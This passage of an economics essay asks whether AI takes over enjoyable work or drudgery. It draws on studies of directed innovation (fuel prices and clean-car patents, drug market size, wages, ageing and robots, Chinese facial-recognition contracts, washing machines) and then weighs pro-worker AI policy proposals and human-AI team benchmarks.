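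Researchers use Claude disproportionately for data analysis. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), it makes up 33.7% of their Claude sessions and 48.1% of their Claude Code sessions, compared with an estimated 27.6% of their working time. Scientists in an accompanying survey rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than analysis. On these figures, AI use isn't concentrated in the part of research that scientists consider most important. Neither company's study measured whether scientists enjoyed the work they handed over, the question that made the MIT paper famous.

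### Programmers and mathematicians

Programmers disagree about whether they have lost anything to AI. In *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a set of interviews Anthropic published in December 2025, one engineer with 25 years of experience called the change the end of an era. Feeling competent at programming had been central to their job satisfaction. Another engineer had expected to miss writing code but found that what they really enjoyed was what the code let them do.

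One of the two engineers valued programming itself, and the other valued the result. AI that writes good code therefore takes over work the first engineer valued doing, while helping the second get the result. This difference helps explain why researchers can't simply mark programming as a valued task in a survey. An illustrator who loves painting is likely to be like the first engineer, while a shop owner who writes her own stock-keeping program is probably like the second.

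AI also lets people program who had never done it before. Huxiu describes a quality inspector at a chemical plant who had no programming experience and built a program to monitor filtration. A former airport operations manager built software for tracking vehicles. People like them didn't know the language they were using was called Python until Claude told them. Any account of how AI affects enjoyable work should include these cases, although someone else may end up maintaining the programs.

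EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, in response to a hypothetical question, the median OpenAI researcher would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, before giving up the most advanced coding agents. This is strong evidence that the agents are useful but not much evidence that they make the work more enjoyable, since a researcher competing with other companies might keep a tool that made every day duller.

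In mathematics, AI does both work that people love and work that few people want. It now finds proofs of well-known open problems, and many mathematicians see finding proofs as the point of their profession. It also rewrites existing proofs so that a program such as Lean can verify them. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that AI agents had done this for the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long.

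The complaint is half right about mathematics. AI does some of the drudgery too, but that won't console a mathematician who wanted to find the next proof herself. Her position differs a little from that of an illustrator who loses a commission. She can keep looking for proofs, though without the prospect of finding them first, and someone who pays for research may keep employing her to understand the ones AI finds.

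First-hand accounts like these can show that a kind of loss or relief exists and what it consists of. Without the engineer's remark about competence, for example, a researcher might record only that AI had saved time. But the accounts can't show how common either reaction is. People with strong feelings are more likely to talk, employees may be careful when their own company is asking, and someone who misses coding in the first month may not miss it in the second year. One operations manager woke at three in the morning and asked Claude how to stand out so that AI couldn't take over all her work. What she told the interviewers was as much about fear as about the work, and she might have answered quite differently if her job had felt safe.

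Even a single job can be hard to sort into parts people love and parts they hate, as OpenAI's figures for its own research illustrate. Between 1 August and 18 October 2026, agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of attempts at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Monitoring sounds like drudgery, and writing difficult code sounds like something a good programmer might want to keep, so on that reading the agents are better at the less appealing task.

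Some researchers might enjoy staying up to watch a training run, while a whole team might avoid working on serving code. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' success rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, but OpenAI warned that this may partly reflect changes in what its researchers delegated. For now, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Many researchers would probably want to keep those tasks the most. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028, but that goal doesn't specify how many of these choices people would still make.

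## Past cases in which innovation changed direction

People still decide what AI systems should get better at, so customers and governments may be able to influence those decisions. Because AI is too young to offer many examples of such influence, most of the evidence comes from cars, drugs and factory machinery.

In all these cases, it is hard to tell whether incentives changed the direction of innovation. Carmakers might design more electric cars because petrol has become expensive, or because batteries happened to improve in the same years. To separate the two explanations, researchers look for a change in incentives unrelated to the technology, such as a fuel tax that rose in one country but not in another.

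### Fuel prices and cleaner cars

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) used this approach in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, with patents from 3,412 firms and individual inventors between 1986 and 2005. They counted patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean, and those on internal combustion engines as dirty.

Fuel prices move differently from country to country, mainly because governments tax fuel differently. A carmaker cares most about prices where it expects to sell, so Aghion and colleagues calculated a separate fuel price for each firm, weighting each country's price by the firm's earlier patents there. For a firm with 20 earlier patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, the American price would count for two-thirds and the German price for one-third, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. A rise in German fuel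 tax would then affect this firm more than a rival with no German patents, even though both could buy the same batteries.

Firms facing 10% higher fuel prices filed about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. Estimates based on fuel taxes alone were smaller, at about 4% more clean patents and 2% fewer dirty ones. The number of patents for more efficient petrol engines did not clearly change, probably because expensive fuel makes efficiency more valuable but petrol cars less attractive.

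The main threat to this result is that countries that raise fuel taxes may also encourage clean cars in other ways because they are worried about the climate. Aghion and colleagues checked this with electricity prices, which climate policy might also raise. Higher electricity prices went with fewer clean patents, as we would expect if inventors were responding to the cost of running each kind of car. The fall in dirty patents was more consistent than the increase in clean patents, which shrank to about 2% and was indistinguishable from zero under one alternative statistical method. Aghion and colleagues doubt that this method suits their data.

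Government research subsidies had no clear effect on clean patents, but they were associated with more patents on fuel efficiency, which most of the money was meant to support.

The study also found strong path dependence. A firm with 10% more past dirty patents filed about 5.6% more new ones, and a firm with 10% more past clean patents filed about 3% more new clean ones. Inventors also tended to follow what other firms were doing in the countries where they worked. The industry had far more experience with petrol engines, so these tendencies strongly favoured further petrol-engine inventions.

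Aghion and colleagues simulated the following decades to see how much this mattered. With fuel prices fixed at their 2005 level, the world's stock of clean patents did not overtake its stock of dirty patents until well after 2030. A permanent 40% price rise brought that date forward to 2020. When they stopped past patents from influencing new ones, the same price rise had much less effect. Path dependence therefore makes a change of direction hard to start but reinforces it once it has started. If AI works similarly, its lead in programming will tend to persist, but so would a lead in paperwork once somebody had paid to build one.

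### Bigger markets and new drugs

As a large generation ages, the market for drugs that treat its illnesses grows, even without any scientific discovery. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used such population trends in the United States to test whether drug companies develop more new drugs for growing markets. A 1% larger potential market led to about 5% more new non-generic drugs.

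In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They measured market size by how much patients, insurers and governments would spend on treating a disease while a drug was under patent. A 1% larger market led to only about 0.25% more new chemical entities. The two studies define markets and new drugs differently, which may explain some of the gap. But one estimate is twenty times the other, so the evidence that drug companies respond to demand is much better than the evidence on how strongly they respond.

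The main concern with Acemoglu and Linn's estimate is that research might have coincidentally become easier in the same years for the diseases that affected the growing age groups. They allowed for earlier trends and for changes in research technology, and the result generally held up.

Demand may also influence products more than it influences the science behind them. In *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins studied Medicare Part D, which expanded prescription drug coverage for older Americans. They found no causal effect of market size on biomedical research in the decade after the program began.

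A larger market should do a lot to speed up the development of household robots if companies mostly need to collect more recordings of housework and make cheaper hands, but it may help much less if the robots need a scientific advance that nobody has made.

### Expensive workers and scarce ones

When low-skilled workers become more expensive, machine makers invent more ways to replace them. In *Induced Automation Innovation*, Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024) combined wage data from 41 countries with information on where each machine maker's customers were. A 1% rise in the low-skill wages those customers paid led to 2% to 5% more automation patents from the machine maker.

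The main reason for doubt is that a booming economy might raise wages and encourage inventors at the same time. But a boom should also have increased patents on other kinds of machinery, and Hémous and colleagues found no such increase. They still can't rule out every policy that might have encouraged automation in particular while wages were rising.

These inventors responded to what workers cost, whether or not the workers liked their jobs. Uncomfortably, this implies that better pay for cleaners could do more to encourage cleaning robots than surveys about how unpleasant cleaning is. The study offers less evidence about programmers and illustrators. The University of Zurich's *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology* reports that the researchers want further work on whether rising high-skill wages have influenced AI.

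*Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) looked at the scarcity of workers instead of wages. Factories rely mainly on people aged 55 or under for manual work, so a country with an ageing workforce has more reason to buy and design robots. Across 60 countries, ageing alone explained about 35% of the variation in how quickly industry added robots between 1993 and 2014. A rise of 10 percentage points in the ratio of older to younger workers was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand industrial workers, compared with an average increase of about 3.

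Ageing also affected what people invented. A 20-point rise, roughly the difference between Germany and the United States, increased robotics patents relative to all patents by 24%.

Technology could affect ageing as well as the reverse, because young workers may move to where the jobs are. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984, which were not a response to robots. Using these predictions made the estimated effect of ageing on robot adoption slightly larger. This check is weaker for the 31 richer countries in the sample, where those birth rates didn't predict ageing as well. Countries that age quickly, such as Germany and South Korea, may also differ from others in ways that favour robots. Comparing each country with itself in two periods gave similar but less precise results.

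Ageing had no clear effect on trade in laundry machines, vending machines or computers. Acemoglu and Restrepo take this as evidence that factories were replacing scarce workers, rather than that older customers were buying more labour-saving products. This weakens the case that an ageing population will be enough to bring about a laundry robot. Many older people would presumably welcome help at home, but the extra demand for machines came from factories. However, the study covers ordinary laundry machines and ended long before household robots could do much.

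### Police cameras and software for shops

The closest case to the question about AI involves Chinese companies that make facial-recognition software. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) examined these companies, which Chinese police forces hire to analyse video from street cameras. The work gives the companies access to enormous numbers of faces. One contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A company can use these images to train a program that follows a suspect from camera to camera, and then adapt it to follow shoppers around a store.

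A police contract also brings money, prestige and useful contacts, any of which could help a company develop products. To isolate the effect of the data, Beraja and colleagues compared companies that all had police contracts but probably received different amounts of data.

1. They matched 7,837 facial-recognition companies with records of nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.
2. For each company's first police contract, they calculated how many high-resolution cameras per person the local authorities had already bought. If the area was above the median, they called the contract data-rich. Otherwise they called it data-scarce.
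3. They counted the software that each company registered with the government before and after the contract. A machine-learning model sorted the products by intended customer.
4. They compared the change at companies with data-rich contracts with the change at companies with data-scarce ones.

Suppose two companies win police contracts of equal value, one in a city full of new cameras and the other in a city with few. Both can tell shops that the police trust them. If the first company then releases more software for shops, the data from the extra cameras might explain the difference, since the payments were the same.

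Over three years, companies with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than companies with data-scarce ones (95% confidence interval about 0.8 to 2.9), an increase of 20% on their output before the contract. They also released 2.9 more government products, so the extra work for the police didn't displace commercial software.

Beraja and colleagues also adjusted for how much each contract paid, how rich the area was and what work the police wanted. The result barely changed. It held when they left out Beijing and Shanghai, and when they left out companies whose first contract was in their home province, where political connections might help most. To test whether prestige explained the result, they looked at subsidiaries of companies that already had a government contract. These subsidiaries had less reputation to gain, but data-rich contracts still made a difference.

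The most serious remaining threat to the result is that companies with data-rich contracts were older and better funded, and had already released more software. Lasting differences like these don't distort the result much, because the researchers compared each company with its own past. These companies also showed no sign of pulling ahead before they won their contracts. But a company that was about to expand might have tried harder to win a data-rich contract, and the researchers had no direct way to account for that.

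The measurements are also indirect. Beraja and colleagues knew how many cameras an area had but not what footage a company received, and the model that sorted products by customer was right only about 72% of the time. I doubt either problem created the effect, since errors like these usually make a real difference harder to see.

Extra data probably wasn't the most valuable part of a contract. Companies with data-scarce contracts also increased their commercial output, by about 5.8 products over three years, which is three times the additional gain from a data-rich contract. The 5.8 figure is weaker evidence of cause and effect, and even a data-scarce contract brings some data. Still, a government that wanted better AI for paperwork might achieve as much by being a demanding customer as by sharing its records.

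The Chinese police wanted surveillance, and better software for shops was a by-product. Governments also hold health records and completed tax returns, which private developers find hard to get. By sharing these records, governments could influence AI's ability to do paperwork without intending to, but the people in them would lose some privacy. VoxChina's summary of this research notes that the gains in innovation in China may also have come with a loss of privacy.

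The study is better evidence that data can speed up one kind of AI than that it can draw effort away from another. Companies made more facial-recognition software for both the police and shops, but the results don't show that they gave up other work to do it.

### What washing machines did to housework

Household appliances are the clearest case in which industry targeted drudgery. Most families saved no wages by buying a washing machine, but millions bought one anyway, so unpaid work can attract inventors if the machine is cheap enough. Washing machines are cheap partly because they don't have to solve the hardest problems in robotics. They move water through the clothes without having to recognise or pick up individual items, which is also why they can't fold the clothes.

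Appliances saved less time than people might expect. In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that they made housework less exhausting but didn't free American housewives from it. Families changed their clothes more often and expected cleaner homes. The machines also replaced other people's help. Many households had sent their washing to commercial laundries, and the washing machine brought that work back into the home. A husband or a hired helper had taken the rugs outside and beaten them a few times a year, but with a vacuum cleaner, the housewife cleaned them every week.

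Later estimates by the economist Valerie Ramey support the same conclusion. American women's hours of housework fell only slowly while the main appliances were spreading, then faster from the 1960s. Men's hours rose over the twentieth century. Average time spent on housework across the whole population was about the same at the end of the century as at the beginning.

Higher standards can use up the time a machine saves. Suppose washing a load by hand takes four hours and a machine cuts this to one. A family that still washes one load a week saves three hours. If it starts washing three loads, it saves only one hour, and with four loads, nothing.

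The family still gets cleaner clothes for its time, but the person who enjoys a fresh shirt every day isn't always the person who washes it. The work also became much easier, since using a washing machine takes less effort than carrying water and scrubbing sheets by hand. The quick reply to Maciejewska, that appliances only led people to own more things to clean, leaves this out, though it is mostly right about hours.

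AI could affect paperwork in much the same way. If AI lets an illustrator write an invoice in a minute, her clients may start asking for one every week, with her hours listed by task. She might then spend nearly as long on invoices as before, though she would probably hate it less.

### How far this applies to general-purpose models

The studies support the economic prediction that inventors respond to lasting changes in prices and demand, and that past work slows the response. They are harder to apply to AI.

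Electric and petrol cars do the same job, so when petrol becomes expensive, some buyers switch to electric cars and carmakers shift towards making them. Invoicing software doesn't replace AI-generated pictures, so a tax on the pictures wouldn't make their buyers switch to it. The tax could still move some researchers and computing power from pictures to invoicing, but only if invoicing were the next most profitable thing to work on.

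A more basic difficulty is that a general-purpose model uses many of the same abilities for different tasks. Even among carmakers, some knowledge carried over. Those with more past dirty patents also produced more new clean ones, although this link was only a quarter as strong as the link with new dirty patents. The overlap may be much larger in AI. For example, robot developers have built on models first trained on text.

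Suppose that each unit of research on invoicing raises a model's invoicing score by 1 point and its illustration score by *s* points, and that research on illustration works the same way in reverse. A developer moves 10 units of research from illustration to invoicing. Invoicing gains 10 points from the new research but loses 10*s* that would have carried over from illustration, and illustration changes by the opposite amount. The gap between them therefore shifts by

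20 × (1 − *s*)

points. If *s* is 0.25, the gap shifts by 15 points. If *s* is 0.9, it shifts by only 2, and the model ends up with nearly the same mix of abilities whatever the developer chose. Nobody has measured *s* for these two tasks. It is probably high for writing letters and filling in forms, and much lower for painting covers and folding shirts.

When abilities overlap this much, it may be easier to change how people use AI than to change what it can do. A studio could buy an agent for its invoices and leave the book covers to its illustrator, even if the same model could do both. Most countries that use industrial robots have made this kind of choice about robots that somebody else designed. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, more than 80% of the roughly 381,000 robots that factories installed worldwide in 2017 came from Germany and Japan. Employers can change their uses of AI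 within months, but only for tasks that AI can already do.

Laundry needs new capabilities, so the studies of patents and drugs are more relevant to it. They describe changes over years or decades, mostly in fields where inventors already had something to build on. For example, carmakers knew how to make an electric car before fuel prices rose. None of these cases shows that a higher price produced a technology that nobody knew how to build, so they are better evidence about paperwork, where developers could buy the missing examples and checks, than about the household robots of ten years ago.

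Slowing all AI development would differ from redirecting it. A tax on all the computing power that AI uses would be like a tax on every car, petrol or electric. It could delay both image generators and invoicing agents, and it might delay household robots even more because they still need so much development. An illustrator might keep her commissions for a few more years, but she would also keep typing her own invoices.

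## Proposals to steer AI and the objections to them

Most economists who want to steer AI want it to raise the demand for workers, which is different from protecting work that people enjoy. A policy could achieve their goal and still leave an illustrator with a secure, well-paid job in which she never paints.

### Which technologies make workers more valuable?

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They distinguish five kinds of technological change and consider only one, the creation of new tasks, unambiguously pro-worker.

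| Kind of change | Example | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at their existing tasks | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Unclear |
| Makes existing machines better | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Unclear |
| Automates tasks | A robot that installs cables | No |
| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | A pulse oximeter, which reads blood oxygen without a blood test | Unclear |
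| Creates new tasks | Fibre-optic networks, which electricians had to learn to install | Yes |

If a better tool lets an electrician wire twice as many offices but the price of each job falls by more than half, she earns less. A pulse oximeter makes a medical technician more useful but takes work from the people who used to draw and analyse blood. New tasks are the exception because they require expertise that nobody was selling before. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that didn't exist in 1940.

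A new job doesn't always involve new expertise. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery. These jobs paid badly because most people could learn them quickly, and Acemoglu and colleagues consider them closer to "more work" than to new work.

Their comparison of two technologies in Hollywood comes closest to the complaint about AI and art. Screenwriters welcomed word processors but resisted AI, including through a long strike in 2023, although both save labour. The word processor saved them retyping, while AI threatened the storytelling that studios pay them for. This explanation is entirely about pay. A screenwriter who loves inventing stories might object to AI even if her income were guaranteed, and none of the five categories covers that objection.

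The economist Joshua Gans raises the more basic objection that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. A tool that gives more people an ability tends to lower the price of that ability, so a technology cannot easily expand what workers can do and also raise the pay for doing it. Literacy stopped earning a premium once schools taught nearly everyone to read and write, yet Gans points out that nobody thinks universal education was bad for workers.

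Acemoglu and colleagues anticipate some of this criticism. They class tools that spread expertise as mixed, not harmful, and say in a note that "pro-worker" and "socially desirable" don't always mean the same thing. That mostly answers the charge of contradiction, but it also means a government needs a further reason to favour pro-worker technology.

Gans also doubts that anyone can tell in advance which kind of technology a tool will be. Acemoglu and colleagues expect that an AI teaching aid that works out what each pupil is struggling with would make teachers' skills more valuable. Gans would like that to be true, but the same aid might let many more people teach well, which would put it in the mixed category.

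Their own example of an app for cleaners supports this doubt. A start-up developed Empowerment Companion with a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities. The app prompts cleaners through each job, shows them how to remove a grease stain and uses a camera to check the result. Amazon uses an app called Flex to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two apps use much the same technology, but they consider only the first potentially pro-worker, because its makers want to give workers more autonomy. If they are right, a subsidy for the technology could pay for either app, and a government that wanted to favor the first would have to regulate how employers use the technology.

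### What is the market getting wrong?

Economists usually want evidence of a market failure before they recommend that a government intervene. With pollution the failure is obvious, because the price of coal leaves out the damage from burning it. Gans finds no equally clear failure in the case for pro-worker AI.

Acemoglu and colleagues describe several failures, and the best supported concerns workers who earn more than they could elsewhere. As an invented example, suppose such a worker produces $35 worth of goods an hour and earns $30, but could produce and earn $25.50 in another job. A machine would produce only $28 worth an hour and cost $20 to run. The firm buys the machine because its profit rises from $5 to $8 an hour. The worker moves to the other job, where she earns $4.50 an hour less. The firm gains $3 of that, and the economy loses the other $1.50.

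Managers may also automate to weaken a union. Developers build what these managers want to buy, and companies that are good at selling automation have little reason to try something else. Start-ups that hope to sell to those companies, or be bought by them, follow their lead. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology among AI researchers, who see a machine that exceeds all human abilities as the field's highest goal.

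These explanations are plausible, but it's hard to say how much they matter together. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that there is no authoritative estimate of how much AI investment goes into automation, and they rely on anecdotes. Employers may also simply find automation more profitable because it works better, though the researchers doubt this.

They propose nine policies:

- using public spending on health care and education to encourage AI that helps staff;
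- hiring AI experts into government;
- funding research on how people and AI can work together;
- awarding prizes through open competition;
- taxing labour and automation more equally;
- enforcing antitrust law;
- giving workers a say in how employers use AI;
- protecting workers' expertise from being copied without payment;
- loosening rules about who may do licensed work.

Gans calls these proposals a "laundry list" with no clear connection to a bias in the market, which is fair for some of them. AI experts would help a government with almost any AI policy, and looser licensing would help nurses partly at doctors' expense, which makes it mixed by the paper's own test.

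It is less fair to the tax proposal, which offers a matching remedy for a clear distortion. American law taxes hiring people more heavily than buying software to replace them. Suppose a worker costs a firm $100 plus $25 in tax, and software for the same job costs $110 plus $5. The firm buys the software because it pays $115 instead of $125, even though the software costs more before tax. With a 15% tax on both, the worker would cost $115 and the software $126.50, so the firm would keep the worker. But equal tax rates would protect a clerk's tedious paperwork as much as a designer's work on brochures, because the tax doesn't depend on whether anybody likes the task.

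Governments could aim their spending more precisely. Government programmes pay for 43% of American health care, so they have considerable influence over what hospitals buy. After a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties, the share of hospitals with electronic health records rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade. A similar programme could reward software that reduces paperwork. The 2009 law shows that a government can quickly change what employers adopt, though doctors who resent typing up notes may not consider electronic records a success.

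### Could officials choose better?

Even if the market steers AI in the wrong direction, officials might do worse. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a generally pro-market think tank, argues that governments lack the detailed knowledge to choose technologies or foresee their effects. Cash machines, which were expected to eliminate bank tellers, made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service. Spreadsheets led to careers in financial analysis, and GPS helped to create ride-hailing and delivery apps.

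Acemoglu and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from ride-hailing. The number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs grew strongly between 2000 and 2018, but their average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the national average. Drivers no longer needed to know the streets, so far more people could do the job. AEI is right that an official in 2000 would probably not have predicted this, and many people wanted the work. But the knowledge of the city that existing drivers had spent years acquiring lost much of its value.

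AEI's examples also all turned out well for jobs. It expects higher productivity to raise wages eventually, but that can take a long time. British weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century, and it took new kinds of work to bring wages in general back up.

Acemoglu had already accepted part of AEI's argument in 2023, when he wrote that the market is best placed to experiment even though its direction can be distorted. If so, governments should probably change how much firms gain from different uses of AI and leave the inventing to firms. Officials would need to know less than if they chose products, but they would still have to decide which uses they want more of. AEI would rather governments invest in training, keep markets competitive and strengthen safety nets.

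### How much output is a higher wage worth?

*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) analyses when a society should accept less output in return for better-paid work. A good safety net can replace some of this steering. Korinek explains the research for general readers in *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation* (Institute for New Economic Thinking). An innovation is better for workers if it makes them more productive instead of replacing them, and if much of the value it creates goes to wages. It also helps if lower prices attract many new customers, and gains matter more when they go to poorer workers.

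In an early version of the paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) imagine a planner who can choose the economy's technology, A, but can't move money from one person to another. Her best choice satisfies

Σᵢ θᵢ · uᵢ′(cᵢ) · F_ℓA · ℓᵢ = 0

Here θᵢ is the weight the planner gives to person i's welfare, and uᵢ′(cᵢ) is how much an extra dollar would improve that person's life, given what they already consume. The person supplies an amount ℓᵢ of labour or capital, and F_ℓA is how much a small change in technology raises or lowers the payment per unit. The product of ℓᵢ and F_ℓA is the change in the person's income. So the planner adjusts the technology until the weighted gains and losses cancel out.

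They apply this to automation. Machines do a fraction A of all tasks, people do the rest, and total output is

Y = (K/A)^A · (L/(1−A))^(1−A)

where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. The owners of capital receive the fraction A of output and workers receive the remainder. If K is 40 and L is 60, numbers chosen for illustration, the results are as follows.

| Tasks automated | Total output | Owners receive | Workers receive |
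|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $100.00 | $40.00 | $60.00 |
| 30% | $97.86 | $29.36 | $68.50 |
| 29% | $97.41 | $28.25 | $69.16 |

A free market automates 40% of tasks, because that produces the most. Suppose the planner gives workers a weight of 0.8 and owners a weight of 0.2, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. She can then compare percentage changes in income. Cutting automation from 30% to 29% of tasks would lower owners' income by 3.8% and raise workers' income by about 0.95%. Multiplied by the weights, both changes come to 0.76, so she stops at roughly 30%. Compared with the free market, workers gain $8.50 and total output falls by just over 2%.

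If the government could transfer money without losing any, it could do better by leaving 40% of tasks automated and transferring $8.50 from owners to workers. Workers would have the same $68.50, but owners would keep $31.50 instead of $29.36. The transfer remains better than this much steering unless more than about 20 cents of each dollar is lost, for example because taxes discourage investment. A country with an inefficient safety net therefore has more reason to steer. In most countries some mixture would be best, since the first small reduction in automation barely lowers output.

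In Costinot and Werning's (2019) model, technological progress is always welcome, even when the government's taxes are limited. Their government can tax labour income and the firms affected by the new technology, so it has ways to respond that the planner in the example lacks. This weakens the case for blocking an innovation in a country with a capable tax system, but it still allows for taxing one, and they give formulas for the tax.

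In a later version of their paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2025) consider robots that can do exactly what workers do. No employer would pay a worker more than a robot costs, so a tax on robots lets wages rise, and a planner who cares enough about workers will impose one. If the robots clean offices, the tax also keeps people in that job.

### When wages stop being the point

Steering AI to raise wages becomes more useful when labour starts to lose its value, but less useful later. At first workers get poorer, so each dollar that a policy adds to their wages does more good, and replacing lost wages through the safety net gets more expensive. Once wages are very low, however, even a large percentage increase is a small amount of money.

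In an invented example with the same structure, a worker receives $10 a day from other sources, and a change in technology raises her wage by 10%. The value of an extra dollar falls with the square of her income and equals 1 in the first row of the table.

| Daily wage | Gain from the 10% rise | Value of each extra dollar | Value of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $4.00 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| $10 | $1.00 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
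| $2 | $0.20 | 17.4 | 3.5 |

Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that a government should rely more on redistribution beyond the turning point. Korinek suggests an income for everyone that grows automatically as the economy earns more from sources other than labour. He also thinks governments should start preparing for this while they steer AI, because steering gives them more time.

Nobody knows how close the turning point is. In February 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues believed that machines able to replace all human expertise were still distant. They argued that AI would usually work better as a partner, because it has to be nearly flawless only when it works on its own. That argument was stronger when the best agent could finish only a few of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. By November the best agent could finish about four in ten, which still left many projects where AI could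 work as a partner.

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that as labour loses value, steering should aim more at human well-being and less at productivity. In the formulas in their 2025 version, when wages reach zero, anyone who finds even the first hour of work a burden stops working, while people who enjoy their work carry on without pay. The best technology is then the one that most improves how people live and how their chosen work feels. Maciejewska could paint all day in such an economy if somebody had arranged an income for her, though she would still want the laundry done.

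### Keeping the job and losing the work

The 2021 version by Korinek and Stiglitz has a separate term for what people get from work besides money, such as meaning, status, company and control over their day. The planner's condition becomes

Σᵢ θᵢ · [uᵢ′(cᵢ) · F_ℓA · ℓᵢ + v_A · ℓᵢ] = 0

where v_A is how much a change in technology makes each unit of work more or less rewarding in itself. The planner will give up some income for pleasanter work. Firms in this model ignore v_A completely, because people supply the same labour however the job feels. In reality some people quit, so employers have a little more reason to care. If everyone receives a basic income, an extra dollar of pay matters less and the second part of the condition matters more.

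A technology can increase demand for workers while taking away the part of the work they enjoy. AI assistants that guide people through complicated work are a standard example of technology that helps workers, and Korinek and Stiglitz use it too. In a footnote, they warn that such assistants may turn people who used to think for themselves into "robots" who mechanically follow instructions. A mechanic with a headset that tells her which part to check next might be more productive, and her employer might hire more people like her. But if she chose the job because she liked working out what was wrong, she would keep the job and lose the part that drew her to it.

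The same could happen in a publisher's art department. If an image generator made covers so cheap that orders multiplied, the publisher might replace ten illustrators with fifteen better-paid people who choose and correct the pictures. Demand for labour would rise, but nobody would paint. An invoicing agent can do the reverse, letting a self-employed illustrator spend more of her week painting while replacing a billing clerk at a larger studio.

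New tasks don't resolve this conflict. Supervising AI agents, which takes up a growing part of the workday at Anthropic, requires expertise that hardly anyone had a few years ago. Creating such work is good for workers by the test that Acemoglu and colleagues use. Some people like the work, but others would much rather write the code themselves.

One policy can sometimes serve both aims. Korinek and Stiglitz show that firms have a reason to simplify jobs until almost anyone can do them, even if this makes production less efficient, because workers who are easy to replace can't demand much pay. They give conveyor belts and fast-food procedures as possible examples. A planner who cared about workers would choose more specialised work. The model shows only that this work would pay better, but many people would probably enjoy it more too.

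### Tests that include a person

Benchmarks are one of the few things that could affect which part of a task people keep. Kulveit and colleagues argue that most tests encourage replacement because they measure whether an AI working alone can match a person. They propose also measuring how much more a person can achieve with the AI than without it. Their scores would cover the quality of the joint result, how smoothly the two work together, and effects on the person, such as learning, mental effort and a sense of control. Enjoyment isn't listed separately, but a designer could easily add a question about it.

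Some evidence suggests that such tests would reward different systems. Kulveit and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and Chan on creative work, in which a language model either wrote the main text or commented on a person's writing. Its comments helped non-experts get closer to the standard of experts. When it wrote the text, experts did worse because they stuck too closely to its draft. Bansal and colleagues found that making an AI as accurate as possible on its own could worsen the joint performance of a person and the AI, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong.

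Researchers and AI companies could start running these tests now, and a large buyer such as a hospital group could ask for the results. Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so Kulveit and colleagues suggest cheap solo tests for early screening, simulated users during design, and real people before release. But simulated users tend to miss fatigue and emotion, so they are a poor substitute for real people when testing whether people still enjoy their work.

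A very capable model could also defeat the purpose of a team score. If the AI does better alone, the highest-scoring team may be one in which the person approves everything the AI produces. The test would have to give credit for what the person contributes, even if the result is somewhat worse, and many employers wouldn't want to buy a system because it scored well on such a test. A good team score also wouldn't stop an employer from using the same model without a person. Kulveit and colleagues want to keep solo tests as well, so developers could still compete on those scores.

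Wang and colleagues propose that benchmarks cover more kinds of work, use more realistic tasks and score results in more detail. Broader coverage needn't take many tasks. The 220 public tasks in GDPval touch nearly half of American job families, while the 12,251 tasks in WebShop, a test of online shopping, touch only about 9%. A benchmark builder could therefore add a lot of neglected office work with a few hundred good tasks.

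Benchmarks that covered all kinds of work would include songwriting as well as invoicing. To favour drudgery, benchmark builders would have to choose tasks by what workers want to hand over, as JobBench does. Even then, a general-purpose model that improved at those tasks would probably improve at many others. There is also little evidence that a new benchmark has changed where developers put their effort.

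### Paying for the chores

Public money could buy the training examples that AI lacks for chores and paperwork. The US government invested close to $3 billion a year in AI research between 2022 and 2024. One per cent of a year's spending, $30 million, would pay people $30 an hour to record a million hours of housework. Figure's contributors upload that much in a little over three weeks, so public recordings would be useful mainly because every robot maker could use them, including small ones.

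The money might achieve more if it were spent on paperwork. At $100 each, $30 million would pay accountants to complete 300,000 invented tax returns, without using any family's private records. The best support for this approach is the Chinese study of facial recognition, in which access to more government data led companies to release more software.

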